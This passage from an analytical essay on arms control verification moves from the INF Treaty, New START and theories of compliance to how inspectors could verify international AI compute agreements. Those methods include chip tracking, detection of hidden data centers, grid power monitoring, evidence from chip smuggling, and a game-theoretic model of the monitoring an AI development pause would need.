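The 9M729 case had almost none of the features that helped at Krasnoyarsk. Inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, and the alleged violation was subtle. The treaty allowed Russia to test long-range missiles from fixed launchers if they were meant for ships or aircraft. US officials said Russia had tested the 9M729 this way and then deployed the same missile on trucks. Russia denied it was the same missile. Washington raised its concerns in 2013 but didn't publicly name the missile until 2017, and it never gave Russia its evidence, presumably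 to protect its sources. The two sides therefore never agreed on the basic facts.

Russia had also expressed doubts about the INF Treaty before, so the threat to end it may not have been much of a penalty. In Iklé's terms, US withdrawal was restorative, in that it freed the United States to build similar missiles but didn't make Russia give up its own.

When a state has hidden a violation well in the past, later inspections that find nothing can fail to reassure others, because they would expect the same result if the state were still cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) reports that Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet US intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that the programs were continuing. The agencies had almost no direct evidence, but they didn't expect to find any because Iraq had hidden its earlier work so well.

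### When inspections reveal too much

Rivals seldom accept the better inspections that might solve these problems, even though an arms race is expensive for both sides and each could in principle prove its compliance by opening its territory. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors would learn more than whether the other side is complying. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

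In their model, one state could arm secretly and another monitors it. Each period, the first state can spend an amount k on a secret weapon, with a probability λ of success. Let S be the most that it could gain from the agreement compared with what it would get after being punished, and W what the weapon would be worth on the same basis. If we ignore interest, cheating doesn't pay when:

p(1 − λ)S ≥ λ(W − S) − k

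The left side is the expected loss from being caught before the weapon is ready, and the right side is the expected gain from succeeding minus the cost of trying.

Suppose S is $20 billion, W is $100 billion, and a month of secret work costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of success. To deter the work, the other side needs at least a 39% chance of detecting it each month. If the chance of success is 5%, a 16% chance of detecting it is enough. Weapons that take a long time to build are therefore easier to limit.

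Inspections can also be too intrusive. Suppose any system with a detection probability above 30% would reveal so much about air defenses that the monitoring state would prefer to attack. Any detection probability between 16% and 30% would then work in the 5% case, but none would work in the 10% case, because inspections strong enough to deter cheating would leave the inspected state vulnerable to attack.

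If inspections revealed no military secrets, however, the model implies that the two sides could always reach an agreement, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. The state that might arm could accept enough monitoring to make detection almost certain, and its rival would be no worse prepared than without a deal. This result assumes that inspections can find everything if the parties allow it, which may be realistic for warships but seems doubtful for a small biological laboratory.

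Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's military buildup over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could monitor construction. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspections because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how weak its forces were. Its navy minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made France doubt that Britain could defend it.

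Iraq's behavior after 1991 fits the theory too. It obstructed inspectors mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the agency that both concealed weapons programs and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. US officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but he seems to have resisted mainly to stay alive.

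The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can reduce the problem. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related facility at any time, then realized that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. American inspectors continuously monitored only one Soviet plant, where they could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was banned without learning the design of permitted ones.

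Some of this evidence is open to other explanations. Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on what officials said about espionage, and SIPRI gives examples of governments that used verification as an excuse to avoid treaties they didn't want. Podvig and Woolf credit the INF Treaty mainly to better relations between the superpowers. Vaynman also gives politics a larger role in her later work, which New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarizes. She argues that uncertainty created by domestic changes, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise could have had that effect. The espionage problem was still real, since negotiators argued about inspections until the end, after they had settled the limits.

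The problem is worst for technology with both civilian and military uses, which Vaynman and Volpe examine in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Daley uses their work to explain why bans on biological weapons are so hard to verify. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and inspectors who check it may see trade secrets.

He expects AI to cause similar trouble. Records that show whether a training run stayed within a limit might also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power. As AI gets better at analyzing such records, sharing them reveals more, so countries may agree to share less. Daley suggests letting inspected countries check exactly what information leaves their data centers, but he acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

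### Do states comply because of the treaty?

Most states keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time. In their 1993 article *On Compliance*, the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes saw this as encouraging and argued that governments generally intend to keep the agreements they sign. They attributed most failures to ambiguous text, governments' lack of money or control to carry out the agreement, or the time compliance takes. If so, clearer rules, technical help and patient discussion should improve compliance more than punishment does. Political scientists call this the managerial view.

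George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance may only show that states sign undemanding treaties. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Suppose 20 countries plan to build fewer than 100 missiles each and ten plan to build more. If only the first 20 sign a treaty limiting each country to 100, compliance is perfect but the treaty prevents no missiles. Deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat, so they need harsher punishment. Good compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that deeper ones would survive without enforcement.

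Knowing what governments planned before they signed helps to tell these views apart. Podvig and Woolf find that some of the Cold War treaties mostly formalized choices about forces that the two sides would probably have made anyway. The ABM Treaty limited missile defenses after the US Senate had nearly cut off their funding and the Soviet Union had already scaled back its own program. Compliance with limits like these is weak evidence that a treaty restrained anyone.

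The INF Treaty and START were deeper. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and START cut the warheads on long-range missiles and bombers by nearly half. Both sides made these reductions, which counts against the idea that states only sign shallow treaties. But relations had improved before the negotiations succeeded, so the two governments may have already wanted smaller forces. These treaties also had much stronger inspections than earlier ones, as Downs and his colleagues would expect. The Biological Weapons Convention required the Soviet Union to give up weapons it wanted to keep but included no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a massive scale.

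The causes of violations only partly support the managerial view. Podvig and Woolf report that many early disputes arose from vague treaty language and that the joint commissions resolved numerous technical issues. The CFC-11 case also fits this view, insofar as the violators were companies that the Chinese government had failed to control. But the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programs were deliberate government policies, which better drafting or technical help wouldn't have stopped. At Krasnoyarsk, the treaty's text was fairly clear, and the Soviet Union gave way only once it stood to lose something it wanted.

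Counting violations probably overstates the support for the managerial view. Governments openly discuss violations caused by misunderstanding or lack of capacity but hide deliberate ones, so the deliberate ones are less likely to appear in the record. A rare deliberate violation can also matter more than all the others combined.

Statistical studies of other treaties have tried to separate the effect of signing from the characteristics of the countries that sign. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments abroad mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein showed in 2005 that these countries already differed from the others before signing, and that the rule's apparent effect shrank considerably once she accounted for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then used a different method and still found an effect. Prior differences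 between countries therefore seem to explain some of the compliance, but the studies disagree about how much. Arms control has too few treaties and parties for a similar analysis.

Each view probably describes a different kind of violation. Management works when a government wants to comply or has no strong reason not to. When a government expects to gain a lot from cheating, the other parties need a good chance of detecting the violation in time and a response that leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied.

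### New START without inspectors

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was the last treaty limiting their nuclear forces. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, though the limits remained in force. In early 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. Russia promised to keep observing the limits. The United States then stopped sharing data as well.

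There was no sign of a large buildup over the next two years. In its report on 2024, the US State Department concluded that Russia had not gone far above the limits. But the department could no longer confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit all year, and thought Russia might have slightly exceeded it at times.

This is roughly what Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts. Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers, and new ones take years to build, so verifying the limit on them took little cooperation. Inspectors used to check the number of warheads inside missiles, which satellites can't see. Without inspections, each side could still be fairly sure that the other had not gained a decisive advantage, but could no longer detect small violations.

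The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Moscow had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if Washington did the same. Six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had instead said it wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement had still not begun (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). The leaders of the United States, Russia and China then agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, a much weaker commitment than a limit on weapons, according to an article from Russian state media (Blinova,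 *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

Either country could add warheads to its existing missiles much faster than it could build new missiles. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), another Russian state media report, quotes a Russian diplomat who said in July that Washington had confirmed it was ready to add warheads to existing missiles, but was not yet talking about directly increasing its number of warheads.

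If both arsenals stay near the old New START limits for several years, the treaty was probably doing little to restrain either side toward the end. A rapid increase would suggest that it had been restraining them, even without inspectors. But the evidence will be hard to interpret, because China's growing arsenal gives the United States a reason to build up whatever Russia does.

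## Compute rules: how much hidden AI hardware inspectors can find

Hardware is the easiest input to advanced AI to count. Algorithms and training data are files that anyone can copy. Electricity use leaves records, but accounting for all of it would mean monitoring most of the economy. AI chips are specialized and expensive, and developers need thousands of them for months to train a leading model. Baker and colleagues therefore build their verification scheme on accounting for compute. If inspectors know where all the large collections of chips are and what each has been used for, nobody can run a large project in secret.

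Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: checking how declared data centers use their chips, tracking new chips from the factory to a data center, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that these concentrate on the first task. As the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, they expect finding undeclared chips to become impossible before the other two tasks do.

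### Checking declared data centers

An inspector walking through a data center can see that the chips are running, but not what they are computing. The inspector needs to know whether the operator did the work it declared, and whether it did anything else.

Inspectors can check the declared work by repeating a small part of it. Suppose a company trains a model over three months and saves a copy every day. It gives the inspectors these copies, the training data and the code, under controls that stop them from taking anything away. The inspectors choose a few days at random, redo the computation from one copy to the next on machines that both sides trust, and see whether the results roughly match. Redoing the whole run would take as much computation as the original, but a company that doesn't know which days the inspectors will choose can't safely lie about many of them. Baker and colleagues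 warn that a company might be able to fabricate a record that passes this test, so inspectors would need further tests to catch that.

To look for undeclared work, inspectors can measure how much power the chips use, estimate from that how much computing they did, and subtract what the company declared. But if a data center has 100,000 chips and inspectors can only estimate its total work to within 5%, they can't rule out an undeclared project that uses 5,000 of them.

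Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) introduced the chip-sampling calculations used in this field. In his scheme, each chip occasionally saves a trace of the model it is working on, and inspectors examine the traces on a random sample of chips. Suppose a country has 1 million registered chips and a banned training run uses 10,000 of them. By the earlier sampling formula, a sample of 230 chips has a 90% chance of including at least one from the banned run. If the run uses only 1,000 chips, inspectors need to sample about 2,300. Inspectors can therefore detect larger runs with smaller samples, provided the chips are registered and the traces are genuine.

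Baker and colleagues combine these and other methods into the six layers mentioned earlier:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the programs and data they ran | Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in chips they have already sold |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy some of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
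| Analog sensors | Sensors record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers repeat parts of the work | Imprecise, and may require millions of sensors |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments collect their own evidence | Other parties can't easily check it |

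The last three layers could start soon, because they need little new technology. The technical layers are less ready. In 2024, Intel reported 55 newly discovered vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security features. Replacing 4 million AI chips with such a flaw would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 per chip. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers had made much more progress.

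The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI together and inspect each other's data centers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, report that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. If these figures are right, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

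If inspectors can't establish what some chips are doing, the agreement can require the operator to switch them off as a fallback. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors can check that a chip is off much more reliably than they can check what a running chip computes. But a shutdown also stops permitted work, so governments would probably accept it only for short periods or in an emergency.

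### Tracking new chips

A few companies control the main steps in making advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new chip. China has producers too, such as Huawei and the manufacturer SMIC, so an agreement would also have to cover them.

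Recording a chip at the factory doesn't show where it goes next. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors follow random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. An inspector would pick serial numbers from the register and ask the owners to produce those chips. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, an inspector who asked for 230 would again have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. Owners of small numbers of chips could be exempt, although a large exemption would make the total harder to account for.

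As a last resort, governments could halt chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because factories for frontier chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. If an agreement must control less powerful chips, a secret factory becomes easier to build, though it would still be larger than the hidden data centers it supplied.

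Control over new chips also makes the third task much easier. If no new chips can leave the system, inspectors only need to search for chips that were already missing when the agreement began.

### How detection weakens with size

A large data center gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment often distinguishes it from other buildings. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip) uses about 10 megawatts (MW). It may occupy only 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is suspicious.

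These signs fade as the facility shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power use | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Unusual cooling equipment, usually visible to satellites |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive from outside, since it fits in a 12-meter container |

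The 10 MW limit comes from a test of a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. With so few small facilities, and none between 3.2 and 10 MW, the test can't show exactly where detection starts to fail. Intelligence agencies may also do better than researchers using public images.

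Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility would certainly notice a customer that draws 10 MW day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much continuously. A customer with a steady load of 0.1 MW is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

These figures all apply to facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors couldn't fully rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They acknowledge that their evidence on concealment is thin. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches of suspect sites only as supplements. They rely more on tracking chips and on the people involved, because these methods can still work when a violator spreads its chips across many sites.

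### How much existing hardware could governments trace?

The published estimates look very inconsistent. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that, under its plan, the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

Most of the difference comes from what each figure measures:

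| Share of chips | What it measures | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Chips in facilities that Epoch AI located | Public sources, for the largest data centers only |
| 78% | Chips that Epoch AI traced to an owner | Public sources |
| About 95% | Chips left after subtracting about a million that nobody could account for | A rough judgment by Koopmanschap and Barten |
| 98.5% | Chips that two cooperating governments could track down | A forecast by the AI Futures Project |

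Epoch AI wasn't trying to find every data center, and it had to confirm locations from permits, company documents and satellite images. It could name the owners of 15.7 million chips, far more than it could place in specific buildings. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

Governments could learn much more than researchers. According to Astral Codex Ten, most chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and the plan is for investigators to trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that owners could declare. Governments could also require owners that already appear in Epoch AI's data to say where their chips are.

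A figure well above 15% is therefore plausible, but nobody has tested whether it would reach 98.5%. Customer records show who bought a chip, but the buyer may have resold it. The records are also least reliable for the chips inspectors most need to find. Missing 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would mean missing about 300,000, while Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure is about a million, so the remaining disagreement is larger than it looks.

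Even a small percentage of the world's AI hardware can be a large amount, and that amount grows with the total. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% would be 3 million. So a good tracing record is more reassuring when inspectors achieve it early, before the stock has grown.

### Random inspections for many small sites

Developers can divide a model's training among many small sites that train separately and exchange updates from time to time. None of these sites would be visible from space, but a violator would need many of them, and inspectors have to find only one to discover that something is wrong.

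In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates how many inspections this would take in the United States. He starts with sites of 16 H100 chips, the largest size that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a site uses about 26 kilowatts (kW) around the clock, as much as 20 American homes.

If a site with hidden AI hardware has its own electricity meter, its constant power use stands out, because most businesses use much less power at night. In one sample of 796 buildings that each averaged more than 50 kW, only six had nearly constant use in a typical month. Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were once stealing power at an estimated 4,000 sites, each using perhaps 20–40 kW. The utility compared the power it sent into each area with the amount its meters recorded,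 and cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

Hidden chips are harder to find at a site that shares a meter with a much larger user. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 commercial and industrial sites in the country use so much power that 16 extra chips would go unnoticed. He assumes that inspectors visit these sites at random.

Let N be the number of possible hosts, S the number that contain part of the secret project, and g the desired chance of finding at least one. If a visit to the right place finds the chips with probability d, the number of visits needed is:

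k = N × (1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)) / d

This is the earlier sampling formula with an allowance for visits that miss. Parshall calculates that a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 sites to finish within two years. Existing proposals for AI agreements would ban runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. For a 95% chance of detection, inspectors would have to visit 1 − 0.05^(1/130), or about 2.3%, of the hosts. That is roughly 5,300 visits over two years, or somewhat under 3,000 a year, compared with about 30,000 a year by US workplace safety inspectors.

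Each site has only about a 2% chance of a visit in the two years, but the violator needs inspectors to miss all 130, and the chance of that is only 5%. The violator can't do much better by hurrying. To finish in one year, it would need about twice as many sites, and the same number of visits per year would still give inspectors a 95% chance of finding one before it finishes.

This partly answers Koopmanschap and Barten's concern about small facilities. They consider whether inspectors could find every facility above a given size, which becomes hopeless as that size falls. Parshall needs inspectors to find only one of many, which may be enough to expose a violation. The other 129 sites would keep running until investigators traced them.

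Larger hidden facilities are easier to find because fewer places could contain them. Parshall estimates that under a thousand sites in the country could house 2,048 chips unnoticed, and inspectors could visit nearly all of them within two years at 329 visits a year. Only about fifty sites could hide a facility of 20,000 chips, all in well-documented industries such as steel and oil refining.

The result for 16-chip sites is less favorable under other assumptions:

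| Assumption | Inspections needed per year |
|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, with every visit to the right place succeeding | 2,649 |
| Only half of those visits succeed | 5,297 |
| Electricity data also miss some sites at smaller users | About 5,000 |
| Inspectors don't know how large the sites are | 6,748 |
| 10^25 operations, with every visit succeeding | 24,112 |
| 10^25 operations, with half of the visits succeeding | 48,224 |

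The size of the training run matters most. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 13 sites, so inspectors have to visit about 21% of all possible hosts. Better algorithms would have the same effect if they let a violator reach a dangerous capability with a smaller run. If half of the visits fail and the electricity data also miss some sites, the number of inspections needed rises from 2,649 to about 10,000.

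Nobody has measured how often a visit would succeed. The formula also treats repeated visits to the same place as independent, which is probably too optimistic. Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own electricity.

Automatic alarms from the grid would reduce the number of random visits, but so far they produce too many false alarms. One false alarm a day on each of 200,000 power lines would add up to about 6 million a month. Parshall doesn't propose sending inspectors to check them all, and he calls for better methods first.

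The most important limitation is that the calculation depends on trustworthy data about electricity use. The method suits a government enforcing rules on its own companies. If a government runs the secret project, it may control the utilities, the meters and the inspectors' access. Foreign inspectors would then have to verify the electricity data or rely on other evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how rival governments would check each other's enforcement.

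### Chip smuggling as a test of weak enforcement

The United States has already tried to control where AI chips go. Since 2022 it has required an export license for the most powerful ones and has denied licenses for China by default, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). The government has tightened and loosened the rules several times since. China never agreed to them, so they test what happens when one country tries to track chips without help from the country that wants them.

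Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a somewhat higher total for China, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but includes compute that Chinese users access remotely.

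Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been smuggled, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived, then raised it to about 530,000 to account for undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese market by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

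The rough agreement is encouraging, but both figures involve a lot of guesswork. In the first method, Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected around 25% of the smuggling, based partly on research about tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 of the reported chips really reached China, a detection rate of 25% implies a total of 520,000 smuggled chips, while 10% implies 1.3 million and 80% only about 160,000. Because the estimate depends on an assumed detection rate, it can't be used to measure how good the detection was.

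It does show that the controls failed to deter many smugglers. A 25% detection rate would deter a violation if the penalty were more than four times the gain, so why didn't it here?

Investigators often discovered chip smuggling after the chips were gone. Epoch AI notes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a regular smuggler can reveal earlier shipments. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Convicting the sellers would punish them without recovering the chips.

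The buyers had little to fear, because selling these chips isn't illegal in China and US courts can't easily punish the sellers or their customers. In 2024, reporters found dozens of distributors in China offering the chips.

The middlemen outside China did face prison and fines, but they could also earn a lot because smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who buys servers for $10 million and sells them for $15 million gains $5 million before expenses. If he keeps the profit even when punished, deterring him requires a penalty worth at least $20 million when the chance of punishment is 25%, and $50 million when it is 10%. The chance of punishment is probably well below the detection rate, since many detected cases are allegations in the press.

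Tighter rules also increased the rewards of smuggling. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers then brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in about three months.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own count at the company's sites came to about 86,000. The difference doesn't prove that the others went to China. But if 50,000 of the 136,000 chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see ten of them at random would have had about a 99% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Routine checks of this kind after the sale could have shown much earlier that chips might be missing.

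The controls probably still made AI chips scarcer in China. Buyers would have been unlikely to pay up to twice the normal price for chips they could easily buy legally. But limiting China's total supply gives little assurance that no large secret project exists.

Smuggled chips would also make a later agreement harder to verify. They passed through shell companies and brokers, so the manufacturers' customer records may lead only to the first buyer. The Chinese government could find and declare the chips, but if it chose not to, they could remain untraced. If 98.5% of today's stock could be traced, the share given by the AI Futures Project, 300,000 chips would remain untraced. Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of smuggled chips is already about twice that.

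## How much detection an AI pause between rival states would need

If two rival states agreed to pause developing more capable AI, each would keep the chips, staff and models it needs to carry on in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both states stop research that makes AI more capable and continue research that makes it safer. If one secretly advances anyway, the other has a limited time to find out and respond before it loses its position. This response window starts at 12 months. The numbers are illustrative, and some of the results depend heavily on them.

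### The deterrence threshold

Each state's payoff depends on what both do:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Both get 2.5 | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | Both get 1.0 |

To get these figures, Gan assumes that a state values survival at 1 and full control over advanced AI at 4. In a joint pause or an open race, each state expects half of the control. After a successful breakout, meaning a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer in time, the violator gets all of it. The chance of a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of AI, is 10% if neither state advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

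Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both then race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the pause.

Now suppose that with probability p, a state discovers its rival's secret advance within the response window. It restarts its own program, and both end up in the open race. Cheating stops paying when:

(1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

p ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

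This is the earlier threshold for cases where detection removes the gain, with a gain of 0.7 and a further loss of 1.5. Iklé thought that merely restoring the balance was a weak penalty. The penalty is stronger here because the violator also prefers the pause to a race, so it loses something when the race resumes.

### Why assurance costs so much more

At the threshold, a state that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success, so the monitoring gives little assurance against a rival that misjudges the odds or values a breakout more than assumed in the model. If a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has just started a secret project and then finds nothing for a whole response window, it should lower its estimate only to 7%. With a detection probability of 95%, the estimate would fall to about 0.5%.

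Better monitoring costs more. In the model, each month of a secret advance carries the same small risk of discovery, so the detection probability over a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the average number of findings per month. Each state pays 27m for the monitoring. It gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it will pay at most 1.5, which buys 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 18 months on average to discover a violation. For a 12-month window, the costs are:

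| Detection probability within 12 months | Findings per month | Cost to each state |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (deterrence threshold) | 0.032 | 0.9 |
| 49% (the most the states would pay for) | 0.056 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0.116 | 3.1 |
| 95% | 0.250 | 6.7 |

The states can afford enough monitoring to deter violations, but 95% assurance would cost more than four times what they gain from the pause. They could afford it only if monitoring cost less than a quarter as much as in the example.

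Monitoring good enough to deter cheating doesn't guarantee a pause, because a state that expects its rival to race will still race. Gan shows that a pause can hold with such monitoring, but not that the two governments would choose one.

### Why the window shrinks

The leader's visible advantage doesn't change during the pause, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could erase it, because both countries keep installing chips, for example to serve customers with existing models. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret project that starts a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day.

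The follower's catch-up time doesn't halve over that year, because most of its early progress comes from copying what the leader already knows, and more chips don't speed that up. It still falls substantially:

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of a 32% detection probability | Highest detection probability the states would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 49% |
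| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 43% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 38% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 33% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 27% |

Deterrence always requires a 32% chance of detection, but inspectors have less and less time to achieve it, so the states have to buy more findings per month. At month 18.9, the window falls to 6.9 months and the cost of monitoring reaches 1.5. After that, both states would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

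A fixed deadline for detection would therefore become too lax. Suppose an agreement requires inspectors to find violations within a year, and the follower starts a project in month 12 of the pause. If inspectors discovered it ten months later, they would meet the deadline, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

Several changes would move the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
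|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous. Each state then gains more by complying and is willing to pay more for monitoring. But the states would also have to verify the safety research, which adds to the cost.

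A two-month delay in restarting shortens the pause by eight months, and a real government might need longer than two months to agree on what the evidence means, take chips back from customers and reassemble research teams. Keeping a restart plan ready could shorten the delay, but the rival might see this as a sign of bad faith, so the agreement should probably permit it explicitly.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for joint US–Chinese regulation, includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's example, deterrence would become unaffordable less than a third of the way through a pause of that length. The window shrinks in the example only because computing power grows, so the states could avoid this by also limiting new chips. But this limit would also restrict ordinary uses of AI, and secret improvements in algorithms could still shorten the window.

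### Rivals that are nearly equal

The example is unusually favorable to the leader. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's knowledge, but this source runs out as the follower catches up, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

A follower with as much computing power as the leader could do the research itself. It would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The most monitoring the states would pay for has only a 22% chance of detecting a violation over 4.4 months, which is below the threshold from the first day. If monitoring cost half as much, they could afford enough to raise that chance to 39%, and the pause could at least begin.

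When both states have equally capable AI, a secret advance puts the violator ahead at once. Whether inspectors have any time to respond then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. The pause can't hold at all if a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is enough, but it can hold until month 12.4 if the violator needs 12 months' worth.

A clear leader brings a different problem if it expects to win most of the control in an open race. With 60% for the leader instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the pause and more to gain from a breakout, and the last month in which the pause can hold falls from 18.9 to 2.9. (This assumes that the states would divide control in the same proportions after a pause.)

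### A much larger prize

Governments might think that a breakout would bring them far more than 3.2. The effect depends on why the prize is larger, as two variations on the example show:

| | Pause | Successful breakout | Open race | Deterrence threshold | Highest detection probability the states would pay for over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 32% | 49% |
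| Only a breakout is worth more | 2.5 | 10 | 1.0 | 83% | 49% |
| Control is worth 40 instead of 4 | 18.7 | 32 | 11.8 | 66% | 95% |

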